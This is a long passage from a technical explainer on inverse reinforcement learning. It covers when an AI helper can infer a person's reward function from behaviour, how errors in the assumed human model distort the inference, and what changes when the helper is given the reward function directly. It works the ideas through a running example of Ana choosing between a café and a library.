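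with one such function for each choice of v. This is the formula for the feasible set with −(1/β) log π(a | s) in place of A(s, a). The behaviour now fixes the penalties, and only v stays free. In other words, unlimited data from one environment determine the reward function up to potential shaping and no further. With ten states and four actions, the reward function consists of 40 numbers. The policy supplies 30, since the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, and leaves ten unknown, one for each state.

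Skalse and colleagues show that the same ambiguity remains under Ramachandran and Amir's version of the rule, which uses the ordinary Q∗. Kang traces the result to a 2002 paper by the economists Magnac and Thesmar. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) applies the result to rewards that change over time, where the helper faces a new set of free numbers at every step. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends identifiability results to continuous states and actions.

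Behaviour reveals more about the reward if the reward depends on the state alone. Shaping adds Φ(s) − γ Σ T(s, a, s′) Φ(s′), which usually depends on the action, so most shaped versions of a state-only reward are no longer state-only. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour determines a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when, for every non-constant potential Φ, there is at least one state where the expected value of Φ in the next state depends on the principal's action.

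The person who chooses each hour between the garden and the kitchen meets this condition, because the two actions lead to different places. If they choose the garden 90% of the time, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9, then R(garden) − R(kitchen) = log(9)/0.9, or about 2.44. When we assumed perfect choices, the same data gave only R(garden) ≥ R(kitchen).

Suppose a man spends each morning in one of two offices and each afternoon in one of two parks. His behaviour shows how much he prefers one office to the other and one park to the other. Whichever office he chooses, he will be in a park next, so adding c to the reward of both offices and subtracting c/γ from the reward of both parks changes none of his choices. His choices therefore can't show whether he likes his mornings or his afternoons better. A helper that could free him from one or the other would need to know which he prefers.

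When each action has only one possible outcome, Cao and colleagues check the condition on a map of the environment. The map links two states if the principal can reach either of them in one move from the same state. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if chains of links connect all the states. The two offices are linked, and so are the two parks, but no chain joins an office to a park.

All this depends on the principal making mistakes often enough for the helper to see them. With β = 5, Ana goes to the café with probability 0.9999997 under hypothesis C and 0.9933 under B. Ten trips to the café then raise the probability of C only from 0.50 to 0.517, compared with 0.934 at β = 1. The helper would need nearly 400 trips to become as confident as it was after ten at β = 1. A single trip to the library would make B almost certain, but even if B is true, Ana goes there only about once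 every 149 afternoons.

A more rational principal reveals less here because both hypotheses favour the café. The question at her door works the other way, because the hypotheses disagree about her answer and a higher β makes it more informative:

| β | Probability of C after ten trips to the café | Probability of C after she takes the coffee at her door |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.934 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 0.776 | 0.881 |
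| 5 | 0.517 | 0.993 |

Skalse and colleagues find the same pattern when people compare stretches of behaviour. If people's answers contain Boltzmann noise of a known strength, unlimited answers determine the reward of every possible move. A judge who never errs reveals only how the stretches rank, not how much better one is than another. Skalse and colleagues warn that this advantage of noisy judges depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and real people may not err in that form.

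### The same environment and a new one

Potential shaping doesn't harm a helper that takes over the principal's job in the same environment, because every shaped version of the reward has the same best policy. Skalse and colleagues show that most kinds of data are good enough for this purpose, but error-free comparisons are not when outcomes are uncertain. For example, someone who prefers coffee to tea and tea to nothing hasn't said whether they would prefer a coin flip between coffee and nothing to a guaranteed tea.

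Van der Laan and colleagues do without the true reward. Setting v to zero in Cao's formula leaves the logarithm of the principal's choice probabilities, which they use as the reward. Under hypothesis B with β = 1, Ana goes to the café 73.1% of the time and to the library 26.9% of the time. The logarithms are −0.313 and −1.313, so the café is correctly rated better by 1. They prove that this reward gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, and that it also predicts what the principal would do if some options disappeared. The method generally fails if the transition probabilities or the discount factor change.

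A helper usually changes the transitions, because its actions affect where the principal's actions lead. Cao and colleagues point out that economists call this danger the Lucas critique.

The problem gets worse if rewards depend on what happens after an action. Suppose a machine at the café gives Ana coffee half the time and tea the other half. A reward of 2 for coffee and 0 for tea makes the trip worth 1 on average, and so does a reward of 1 for each, so an observer can't tell from her trips which reward function she has. But if the helper installs a machine that serves only tea, the trip is worth 0 under the first reward function and 1 under the second.

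Skalse and colleagues prove this as a theorem. Whatever expected rewards we assign to the actions whose outcomes differ between an old and a new environment, some reward function gives exactly those expected rewards in the new environment and still fits the principal's behaviour perfectly in the old one. Data from the old environment therefore guarantee nothing about those actions. A designer can avoid this result by using rewards of the form R(s, a), which don't depend on the next state. But for Ana, this means assuming that a trip to the café is worth 1 whatever the machine serves.

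### Narrowing the set

**Several environments.** One remedy is to watch the principal in a second environment. The true reward function must satisfy Cao's formula in both, and subtracting one version from the other removes it:

(1/β) log(π(a | s)/π̃(a | s)) = ṽ(s) − v(s) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) v(s′) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s, a, s′) ṽ(s′)

The tilde marks the second environment. With ten states and four actions, there are 40 equations for 20 unknowns. Cao and colleagues prove that if the transitions or discount factors differ enough between the two environments, the equations determine the reward function up to a constant. Without the Boltzmann assumption, the helper learns a little less. Amin, Jiang and Singh have the human demonstrate a series of tasks, and can recover a state-only reward up to a constant and a scale factor.

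Ana's doorstep can serve as the second environment. If B is true, her walks show that the café trip is better by 1, and her choices at the door show that a coffee is worse than a book by 1. The difference of 2 is the penalty for the longer walk, which we could not infer from her walks alone. This calculation assumes that she values a coffee at home as much as one in the café. Similar environments are also of little use in practice, because the equations then magnify small errors in the estimated policies.

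Normalisation, the usual remedy in economics, treats the reward of one action in each state as known. GLADIUS also uses it. In Rust's study of bus maintenance, that action was replacing the engine. Kang shows why one known reward per state is enough to determine the others. The choice probabilities give the differences between the values of the actions, and the known reward then gives an equation for the value of each state. These equations have only one solution, and the other rewards follow from it. Van der Laan and colleagues also allow other assumptions, such as a known average reward over several actions.

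Kang calls this a normalisation and not a restriction, since it doesn't rule out any behaviour. That is true in the environment where the data come from, but in a new one a wrong anchor leads to wrong advice. If a designer assumes that Ana doesn't mind either walk, her behaviour under B fits perfectly with a coffee being worth 1 more to her than a book. The helper will then bring her coffee every afternoon, and watching more of her walks won't correct the mistake.

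**Structural assumptions.** A designer can also limit the form of the reward function, for example by assuming that it depends only on the state. Methods that rely on this assumption often need others too. Kang examines adversarial IRL, which trains a classifier to distinguish the principal's actions from a program's and then splits the classifier's score into a reward and a potential. He finds that the split recovers the reward only if the reward depends on the state alone, actions have deterministic outcomes, the data cover a well-connected set of states, and training reaches its exact optimum. If any of these conditions fails, the shaping ambiguity returns.

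A deadline can help an observer infer the reward function if that function stays the same over time. A person with ten minutes left plans differently from one with an hour, so watching both is a little like watching the same person in two environments. Cao and colleagues prove that this can determine the reward up to a constant, provided that the actions are varied enough and the observer knows what the final state is worth. The observer must also watch many runs from start to finish.

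Shehab and colleagues study rewards that change, but rarely. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the task, using one reward function for as many steps as it can explain and starting a new one when no single function fits. They prove that this finds an explanation with the fewest possible switches. Preferring the simplest explanation is sensible, but it would give the wrong one for a principal whose tastes change every hour.

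**Chosen experiments.** Watching a principal in many environments takes a lot of time if someone has to demonstrate the task in each. A robotics laboratory can easily change an object's weight or friction, but every demonstration requires a skilled operator. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner choose where the next demonstration takes place. The learner first goes through the available environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly requests demonstrations in whichever environment would provide the most information about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

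Villin and colleagues prove that after n rounds, the loss from using the learned reward in the worst of the available environments shrinks roughly as 1/n, however many environments there are. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. In environments other than the available ones, some error may remain no matter how many rounds there are, because none of the available choices reveals the missing part of the reward. The method also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows β. If β is wrong, the guarantee weakens by an amount proportional to how far the principal is from optimal under the assumed model.

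### How much data it takes

Real helpers have limited data, and the rates at which they learn apply only to what behaviour can reveal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that for rewards built from known features, the squared error in the weights falls as 1/n with the number of demonstrations. They count error in each direction according to how strongly that direction affects the principal's behaviour. A direction that doesn't affect behaviour, such as the one that trades Ana's walk against her book, adds nothing to the total. The helper can therefore have an error close to zero by this measure and still not know which item to bring.

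Zhao and colleagues ask whether IRL needs more data than ordinary reinforcement learning. Their setting has S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. For the states in its records, the helper also sees what the principal would do. It estimates the transitions and the principal's policy from counts and puts them into the formula for the feasible set. Then it subtracts a penalty from the estimated reward wherever it has few records. This keeps the estimates from being too high, so that a planner doesn't head for states that look good only because the helper has few records of them.

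For the whole feasible set and a small error ε in value, the rates are as follows, leaving out logarithms and constants:

| What the helper has | Episodes that are enough | Episodes that any method needs in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of records | H⁴S²C∗/ε² | H²SC∗ min(S, A)/ε² |
| The chance to explore for itself | H⁴S²A/ε² | H³SA min(S, A)/ε² |

C∗ measures how badly the records cover the states and actions that matter for the policy in question. It is 1 when the records come from the principal and the policy in question is the principal's own. Halving the error takes four times as many episodes in every case.

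Zhao and colleagues' method for IRL with fixed records can need up to S times as much data as ordinary reinforcement learning, because it has to be accurate for every V at once rather than for a single reward function. Doubling the number of states can therefore quadruple the data instead of doubling it. When there are at least as many actions as states, their lower bounds show that no method can avoid needing this extra data in the worst case. Their conclusion that IRL is "no harder than standard RL" in this setting leaves out this factor.

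The guarantee covers the feasible reward set, not the principal's true reward function. A helper with ε close to zero can identify the reward function for each choice of V and A, but not which choice is the principal's. The set still includes the zero reward function. Zhao and colleagues also give guarantees for using the learned rewards in a second environment if it is similar enough to the first. A helper that gives people new options may make the environment too different for those guarantees to apply.

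A helper with direct access to the reward function doesn't have to narrow down a set of candidates. If B is true, it looks up the walk to the library and gets −2, looks up the book and gets 2, and brings Ana the book on the first afternoon. It can do this without knowing β or waiting for her to make a mistake, and it can also look up the reward for the swimming pool.

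## Choosing a model of how the principal acts

An inferring helper starts from the principal's actions, which depend on what she wants, what she believes about the world, and how she turns wants and beliefs into a choice. IRL programs usually assume the beliefs and the way of choosing, then solve for the reward. If an assumption doesn't match how the principal acts, researchers call the model misspecified, and the mistake ends up in the inferred reward function.

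Ana's helper has assumed so far that she knows both places, compares the two trips and usually takes the better one. Suppose hypothesis B is true and she prefers books, but she visits the café out of habit and would go there whatever the rewards were. The helper can't learn from her trips whether she prefers coffee or books. It still counts each trip as evidence for C, and gives C a probability of 0.934 after ten trips and 0.995 after twenty. It then brings her a coffee every afternoon, which is worth 1 to her. If it had never watched her and had flipped a coin each day, she would have averaged 1.5.

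Now suppose B is true and Ana does compare the trips, but she thinks the library is closed. She expects to lose 2 by walking there and to get no book.

| Explanation | Café trip, as Ana sees it | Library trip, as Ana sees it | Probability of a café trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, and she knows the library is open | 2 | −1 | 0.953 |
| B, and she knows the library is open | 1 | 0 | 0.731 |
| B, and she thinks the library is closed | 1 | −2 | 0.953 |

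The first and last rows predict the same behaviour, so these trips can't distinguish them, however many the helper sees. A helper that allows for the false belief at least avoids becoming too confident. If it starts with a probability of ½ for C and ¼ for each version of B, ten café trips raise the probability of C to 0.651, and more trips can never raise it above ⅔. To learn more, the helper has to change what Ana believes or give her a choice where the belief doesn't matter. It could tell her that the library is open, after which a book person would go to the café only 73.1% of the time, or it could offer her both items at her door.

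### A paper left until the last day

In a post from the AI Alignment Forum's value learning sequence, Steinhardt and Evans list several things that an observer can get wrong about a person, including which actions she could have taken, what she knew and her long-term plans. They also work through an example in which the observer is wrong about how she chooses.

Suppose Alice has nine days to write a paper. Writing it lowers her utility by 1 on whichever day she does it, and finishing it raises her utility by an unknown amount R, minus a tiny penalty for each day of delay. A fully rational person would write the paper on the first day or not at all. The observer sees Alice put it off day after day and tries to infer R.

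Steinhardt and Evans ran the inference with two models. The first treats Alice as optimal apart from random noise. After she has waited six days, it assigns very high probability to R being less than 1, which would mean that the paper isn't worth the effort to her. A helper using this model might therefore take the paper off her calendar. But she writes it on the ninth day, and the estimate of R returns to about where it started, because the model can explain the whole sequence only as very noisy behaviour. The second model also allows for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give extra weight to what is near in time, and it never assigns high probability to R being less than 1.

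Allowing for a bias helps only if it is the right one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because the work takes longer than expected. An observer who attributes the missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and a helper might then delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

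### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer can't infer both a person's reward function and their way of choosing from behaviour alone, even if the observer knows the person's whole policy. They call the way of choosing a planner. It is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the person's good sense and biases. The observer has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

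The trouble is that every reward function fits. For any reward function we like, there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed policy anyway. If Ana always goes to the café, for example, all of these explanations fit:

| How Ana chooses | What she wants | What the helper should bring |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best trip | Coffee 2, book 1, walk to the library −2 | Coffee |
| Goes to the café whatever the rewards are | Nothing, since every reward is 0 | It makes no difference |
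| Does whatever pays most right now | Setting off for the café, worth 1 in itself | It makes no difference |
| Takes the worst trip | Coffee −2, book −1, walk to the library 2 | Neither |

Watching the principal in a second environment can remove the ambiguity from potential shaping, but it doesn't help here, because the odd planners can fit the principal's behaviour in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply a theorem by Everitt and co-authors to show that, whatever the helper does, its loss is at least half of the largest possible loss under some reward function that the observed behaviour can't rule out.

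Most people would reject the last three rows as silly, and the natural way to justify this is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward function. Their argument then runs as follows:

1. Any pair that fits also gives us the policy, since we only need to run the planner on the reward function. No pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
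2. Given the policy, a few more lines produce a planner that always returns it, together with a reward function of zero. This pair is about as short as a pair can be.
3. A sensible pair needs more information, because it has to specify which of the person's actions are mistakes and how bad each one is.

A study of anchoring illustrates step 3. In it, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A sensible planner would have to include the size of this effect and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People disagree about such judgements across cultures, and even with themselves when the questions come in a different order.

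Step 3 is the weakest part, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Flipping the sign of every reward and having the planner flip it back adds almost nothing to the length of a program. Even if the sensible pair were the shortest of all, a pair with exactly the opposite reward function would be nearly as short. A preference for simplicity therefore gives a helper almost no reason to choose what Ana wants over the reverse.

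### What modest assumptions achieve

People can work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that to do this, people must share "normative assumptions" they didn't learn from observation alone, such as which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. They hope that a small number of these assumptions, plus a lot of data, will be enough to infer what someone wants.

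Shah and colleagues tried to find such a set. They assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This isn't sufficient, because a person who always minimises the reversed reward function also plans consistently. They therefore also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks.

A helper can use known rewards to rule out some models of how a person plans. Suppose Ana has told the helper that on certain days she badly needs a particular book, and on those days she walks to the library. A planner that always goes to the café would not produce those trips, and neither would one that picks the worst trip. If she plans in the same way on other days, the helper can now rule out both. The modest assumptions therefore let the helper avoid the impossibility result in this case, but they don't refute it,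 because the extra information came from Ana's statement and from an assumption about her consistency. The assumption of near-optimality is easier to make, since nobody has to supply any rewards, but it is least reliable for people with large biases.

Shah and colleagues tested both versions on simulated people moving around a grid. Some of these people gave in to nearby temptations, some misjudged the chance of slipping, and some looked only a few steps ahead. The program used a neural network as the planner. In the version with known rewards, it first trained the network to match the person's behaviour in the tasks where the reward was known. It then froze the network and adjusted the reward in each new task until the network's output matched the person's behaviour in that task.

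Learning the planner could give better reward estimates than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network planned less well than an exact algorithm, which reduced accuracy more than learning the biases improved it, even when the program knew some of the rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that helpers would need a compromise between learning everything from data and building in known biases. Their finding concerns the planning networks of 2019, and a more accurate network would reduce this loss of accuracy.

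### How far a small error spreads

No designer will get every detail of the model right, and Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a slightly wrong model can give a very wrong reward. They measure the distance between two reward functions by how differently they rank policies. The distance is 0 if the rankings are the same, about 0.5 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are opposite. For the standard models, they show that any error, however small, in the discount factor or the transition model makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one.

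For example, suppose someone can walk straight home, for a reward of 5, or take a detour in two stages that are each worth 0 to them. They discount the future at γ = 0.90 and usually walk straight home. An observer assumes γ = 0.89 and considers a reward function that assigns −890 to the first stage of the detour, 1,000 to the second and 5 to the direct route. At γ = 0.89 the detour is worth −890 + 0.89 × 1,000 = 0, so this function fits the behaviour perfectly. At γ = 0.90 the same function makes the detour worth −890 + 0.90 × 1,000 = 10, so a helper that used it with the person's real discount factor would send them on the detour.

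Errors in the transition model can do similar damage, for the same reason as in the example of the café's coffee-or-tea machine. In Skalse and Abate's example, two reward functions agree on the average value of every step on a slippery floor but have opposite values on a dry one, so an observer who misjudges how slippery the floor is may pick the wrong function. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the result for transitions to any policy that can be derived from Q∗.

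A wrong β is harmless by the same measure, since with unlimited data it only rescales the inferred rewards. But this holds only if the helper considers the rescaled reward functions, and Ana's helper doesn't. If C is true and her real β is ⅓, she goes to the café 73.1% of the time. The helper, which assumes β = 1, expects the same rate from a book person, so in the long run it will become certain of B.

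The choice of model also affects how much error is tolerable. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier paper by Skalse and Abate, compares the standard models. The assumption that people are perfectly optimal is not robust to any misspecification. The Boltzmann-rational model is robust to many kinds, still giving a reward function with the right optimal policies, and maximum causal entropy is in between. This is a good reason to prefer the Boltzmann model, though the 2024 results show that it isn't robust to some small errors either.

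### Worst cases and ordinary ones

The detour example needed rewards of −890 and 1,000 to explain a choice worth 5. Few people would find such a reward function plausible, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis covers the worst case. A designer who could exclude implausible functions might avoid some of the problem, as long as the true function isn't excluded too.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they begin with a negative result. If actions are continuous, then for any set of demonstrations there is a person who behaves almost as the model predicts but whose true reward is very far from the one the observer infers. They construct this person by changing the probabilities of exactly the actions that appear in the data, and real biases are unlikely to line up with the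 data in this way.

They then rule out such cases with an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to pick vanilla, raising it further can't make vanilla more popular again. Under this assumption,

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person's real policy and the assumed one

where c measures how strongly the assumption holds, and the divergence (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is zero when the two policies are the same. A better model of the person therefore gives a tighter limit on the error. The divergence in turn grows at most linearly with errors in the discount factor or in the person's beliefs about transitions.

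These limits can be very loose. With four actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the formula allows a divergence of 7.3, which means the person's typical action could be over a thousand times more likely than the model predicts. The theorem is more useful for justifying an expectation of steady improvement than for calculating how wrong a particular helper might be.

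In Hong and colleagues' experiments, better models of the person did lead to steadily better estimates of the reward. They simulated people who were short-sighted, overestimated their control or were still learning the task, and the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the model. They also collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The inferred reward got closer to the truth as the researchers moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards a program trained to imitate these players.

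The two groups' results are compatible, since one covers every possible error and the other covers errors that seem natural. But the experiments were easy in that the unknown reward was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data identify the reward, and they measure error by the distance between parameters. Skalse and Abate object that two reward functions can be very close by this measure and still rank all policies in opposite orders, for example if every reward is tiny and one function has the signs reversed. This can't do much harm when the only unknown is the position of a landing pad, but a function with thousands of parameters can be wrong in many more ways.

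### Biases that make behaviour more informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a biased principal's preferences can be easier to infer than a rational one's if the observer has the right model of the bias. Suppose Ana always picks what looks best to her but forgets about the walk when she decides. She then goes to the café if she prefers coffee and to the library if she prefers books, so a single trip shows which she prefers. If she were fully rational and took the walk into account, her trips would reveal nothing about which she prefers.

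Chan and colleagues simulated biases by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time, for instance by replacing the true transition probabilities with optimistic ones or shortening the planning horizon. They used simulation because nobody knows a real person's true reward function, so they couldn't have checked what the observer inferred. In small random environments, every type of bias except a distorted sense of gains and losses had at least one setting where the observer learned more than it did from a rational person.

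They found the same pattern in a driving simulator with four possible reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into the gap between two cars whatever the reward was, so the observer gained only 0.004 units of information out of a possible 1.386. A driver who planned three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake if the reward for speed was high enough. The observer gained 0.696 units from this driver, about half of what it needed to identify the reward function.

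Using the wrong model harmed the observer's inferences much more than the biases themselves did. When the observer assumed that a biased person was Boltzmann-rational, its conclusions could be worse than its prior, as happened to Ana's helper. The observer often did much better when it assumed the right type of bias, even at the wrong strength. Assuming steep discounting when the person actually had a short planning horizon also worked better than assuming Boltzmann rationality.

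The benefit disappears if the principal doesn't have the assumed bias. If B is true and the helper assumes that Ana forgets about the walk when she actually takes it into account, the helper will be convinced after her first trip to the café that she is a coffee person.

### Inferring biases, beliefs and rewards together

An adviser can learn about a person's biases while helping them. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski's adviser keeps a joint probability distribution over the person's reward function and biases. It assumes that the person first picks an action, then switches to the suggested one with a probability that depends on how much better the suggestion looks to them than their own choice. Each acceptance or rejection is therefore evidence about both the reward function and the biases.

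One of their tests was an inventory problem, where a simulated manager decides how much of three products to make. The manager plans with a single estimate of demand, which may be too optimistic or too pessimistic. These are the average rewards over 20 runs:

| Who decides | Reward |
|---|---|
| The manager alone | 123.7 |
| A program that infers the reward and biases from ten decisions, then takes over | 165.6 |
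| The manager, with advice | 185.5 |
| A program that has the true reward function | 187.6 |

The adviser also did better than versions that assumed a fixed bias or no bias. In a second test, the simulated person was planning a day trip and often refused to consider any sight more than 500 metres from the current route. The adviser that inferred whether the person had this bias again did better than those that assumed the bias was present or assumed it was absent.

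A program's mistakes do less harm when it only gives advice, because the person can ignore a bad suggestion, whereas a program that has taken over will carry out its mistakes. This protection fails if the person's biases lead them to accept bad advice. The tests also made the adviser's task easier, because it was given the general form of the simulated person's behaviour and had to infer only the details. De Peuter and Kaski didn't test what happens when that form is wrong.

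Beliefs are harder to infer than a single bias because people can be wrong about so many things. In the economic models that Rawat and Rust survey, people maximise expected reward given what they believe about the effects of their actions. The common simplifying assumption that these beliefs are correct doesn't hold for Ana, who is wrong about the library. Hong and colleagues cite work by Reddy and co-authors in which a program inferred rewards more accurately by learning people's mistaken beliefs about how a system moves.

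Beliefs and skills also change with practice. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches someone still learning the task. They model the learner either as "no-regret", meaning that its average loss compared with the best fixed policy shrinks towards zero, or as gradually becoming Boltzmann-rational. They prove that the observer can recover the reward for some combinations of learner and inference method, and that no such guarantee is possible for others. For a helper, this means that someone's early attempts are weaker evidence of what they want than their behaviour after practice.

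Researchers now apply IRL to language models too. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes each state by the model's internal activations and treats the state's value as a weighted sum of them. It fits the weights so that a Boltzmann choice between the possible next states reproduces the model's actions, with separate fits for activations from before and after the model reasons. This estimates how much the agent values being in each state, which isn't the same as its reward there. The agent may value a room because it likes the room, or because it believes, perhaps wrongly, that the room leads to the exit.

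Looking inside an agent could in principle separate the two. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player who calls a bet. She may want the money and have worked out from her cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and think from his confident manner that he has the better hand. She takes the same action either way, though in this hand the two reward functions are opposites. If she were a computer program, we could read the code to see which calculation she made, provided we understood what its variables stood for. A method that only uses activations as features to fit to actions doesn't identify the calculation in this way.

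### Signs that the model is wrong

A good fit to past behaviour is weak evidence that the helper's model of a person is correct. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model with the right goal but a few errors in the details could easily score lower, and a designer who compared the two only on accuracy would choose the wrong one.

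New situations are a better test, especially ones where the rival explanations predict different choices. After ten café trips, Ana's helper expects her to take the coffee at her door about 70% of the time. If she actually prefers books and only has a habit of getting coffee at the café, she will take it only 27% of the time. Once she has taken three more books than coffees, the probability of C falls below one half.

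Behaviour can also be too regular for the model. A coffee person with β = 1 should go to the library about five times in a hundred afternoons. Suppose the helper had started with a 10% probability that Ana always goes to the café out of habit, whichever item she prefers, and had divided the rest equally between C and B. Ten café trips in a row would raise the probability that she prefers coffee to 0.82. After a hundred, it would fall back to 0.52, because habit would have become by far the best explanation. Including an explanation in which behaviour reveals nothing about the reward is an easy precaution.

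A helper's confidence is a poor guide to whether its estimate of the reward is right. In De Peuter and Kaski's day-trip test, the programs ended up with low uncertainty and large errors because the true reward function wasn't among the candidates they considered. A designer should therefore compare confidence with a separate measure of how well the help is going, such as the rate at which people reject advice. In their experiments, that rate fell as the adviser's estimate of the reward improved. If Ana's helper becomes surer every week that she wants coffee while more and more of the cups go cold, the designer should suspect the model of how Ana acts before collecting more data on her walks.

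A helper that is given Ana's reward function could be just as wrong about her habits and beliefs, and so go to the wrong place to meet her, but it would still be carrying the right book.

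## Giving the helper the reward function

Suppose someone gives Ana's helper her reward function, and it turns out to be hypothesis B. The helper now knows that she prefers books, even though it hasn't yet seen her go anywhere.

An inferring helper tries to recover the reward function from a policy, but many reward functions lead to the same policy. A helper with direct access is given one reward function and uses it to work out what to do. It needs a model of how Ana acts only to predict her actions, not to learn what she wants.

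Direct access to the reward function helps most in situations Ana has never faced, such as when a café has switched to serving only tea. But the function has to include a value for tea, not just for a "trip to the café".

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that a designer who could specify the correct reward function could program it in. A written function may be wrong or incomplete, but even a correct one gives the helper only a goal. To hand Ana her book as she leaves, the helper still has to predict which way she will go.

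### One reward function, two views of the world

In what Dimitrakakis and colleagues call the Helper-AI problem, both players have the same reward function and can differ only in their models of how the world works. Their motivating example is a self-driving car with a human driver who can take the wheel. The car and driver share the goal of a good journey, but people tend to give too much weight to rare events, so the driver may override the car when it is driving well.

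Their model, the multi-view decision process, has these parts:

- a set of states, and a set of actions for each player
- one reward function ρ(s), with values between 0 and 1, and one discount factor γ
- the helper's transition model μ₁, which is correct
- the human's transition model μ₂, which may be wrong

Both players see the state and act simultaneously. Let u₁(π₁, π₂) be the discounted total reward that μ₁ predicts when the helper follows π₁ and the human follows π₂, and let u₂(π₁, π₂) be the total that μ₂ predicts. The players always receive the same rewards but may expect different ones.

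The helper commits to a policy at the start. The human sees it and chooses the best response according to μ₂:

B(π₁) = the policy π₂ that maximises u₂(π₁, π₂)

Economists call a game with this order of moves a Stackelberg game. Few drivers would calculate a best response, but Dimitrakakis and colleagues mean it to represent how people behave once they are used to the car. The helper must find the policy π₁ that maximises u₁(π₁, B(π₁)), the reward it can expect given how the human will react.

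Three outcomes are worth comparing:

| Outcome | What the helper does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| Joint optimum | Its half of the best joint plan | The other half |
| Informed helper | The best policy, given how the human will respond | The best response under μ₂ |
| Naive helper | Its half of the best joint plan | The best response under μ₂ |

Under the correct model, the joint optimum does at least as well as the informed helper's outcome, which does at least as well as the naive helper's. This is because no pair of policies can beat the best pair, and the informed helper could always choose the naive policy. Direct access to the reward function closes neither the gap between the joint optimum and the informed helper, which comes from the human's mistaken beliefs, nor the gap between the informed and naive helpers, which comes from the naive helper not knowing about those beliefs.

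### How much a wrong belief can cost

Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove a limit on how far the naive helper can fall short of the joint optimum:

loss ≤ 2γ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖₁ / (1 − γ)²

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖₁ is the largest total difference between the two models' next-state probabilities for any one state and pair of actions, where the total is the sum of the absolute differences over every next state.

With γ = 0.95, the limit is 760 times this difference. Rewards are at most 1 per step, so no policy can earn more than 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 in total, and the limit is uninformative once the difference exceeds about 0.026. Suppose the true chance of an accident in some lane is 0.5% and the driver thinks it is 2%. The driver's estimates for "accident" and "no accident" are each off by 1.5 percentage points, so the difference is 0.03 and the limit is 22.8. Since this is more than 20, the theorem does not rule out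 the naive helper losing all of the reward.

The formula is still informative about very small errors, because the limit shrinks to zero as the difference between the two models does. By contrast, Skalse and Abate showed that when the reward function is inferred, even a tiny error in the assumed transition model can remove any guarantee that the inferred function ranks policies better than an unrelated one would.

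A second limit depends on what the human does rather than on what they believe. It is γ/(1 − γ)², or 380 at γ = 0.95, times the distance between the response the helper aimed for and the one it got. The distance gives more weight to states where the human's actions have a large effect on what happens next. A driver who has badly mistaken beliefs about accidents but never touches the wheel therefore causes no loss. This measure is more sensible, but the multiplier is still large. One conference reviewer of the paper by Dimitrakakis and colleagues wrote that they had gained no intuition for how tight these quantities are, and another found it hard to see whether the limits are non-trivial.

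### Planning around someone else's mistakes

Even if the helper knows μ₂ exactly, finding the best policy is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every large problem. The proof shows that any game between two players with different goals can be rewritten as a multi-view decision process. Earlier work had shown that finding the best policy to commit to in such games is NP-hard. A cooperative problem can be as hard as one with conflicting goals because players who expect the same pair of actions to lead to different states also expect different rewards from it, which is enough to reproduce a conflict.

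Another difficulty is that the human's choice now depends on what the helper has committed to do later. The best policy may therefore depend on which states came before, which never happens in an ordinary MDP. Dimitrakakis and colleagues use an approximate method that works backwards from the end:

1. Choose a number of steps, and set the value of everything after the last one to zero.
2. For each state and pair of actions, compute Qᵢ(s, a₁, a₂) = ρ(s) + γ Σ μᵢ(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) Vᵢ(s′) for both players, each with their own transition model and their own values for the next step.
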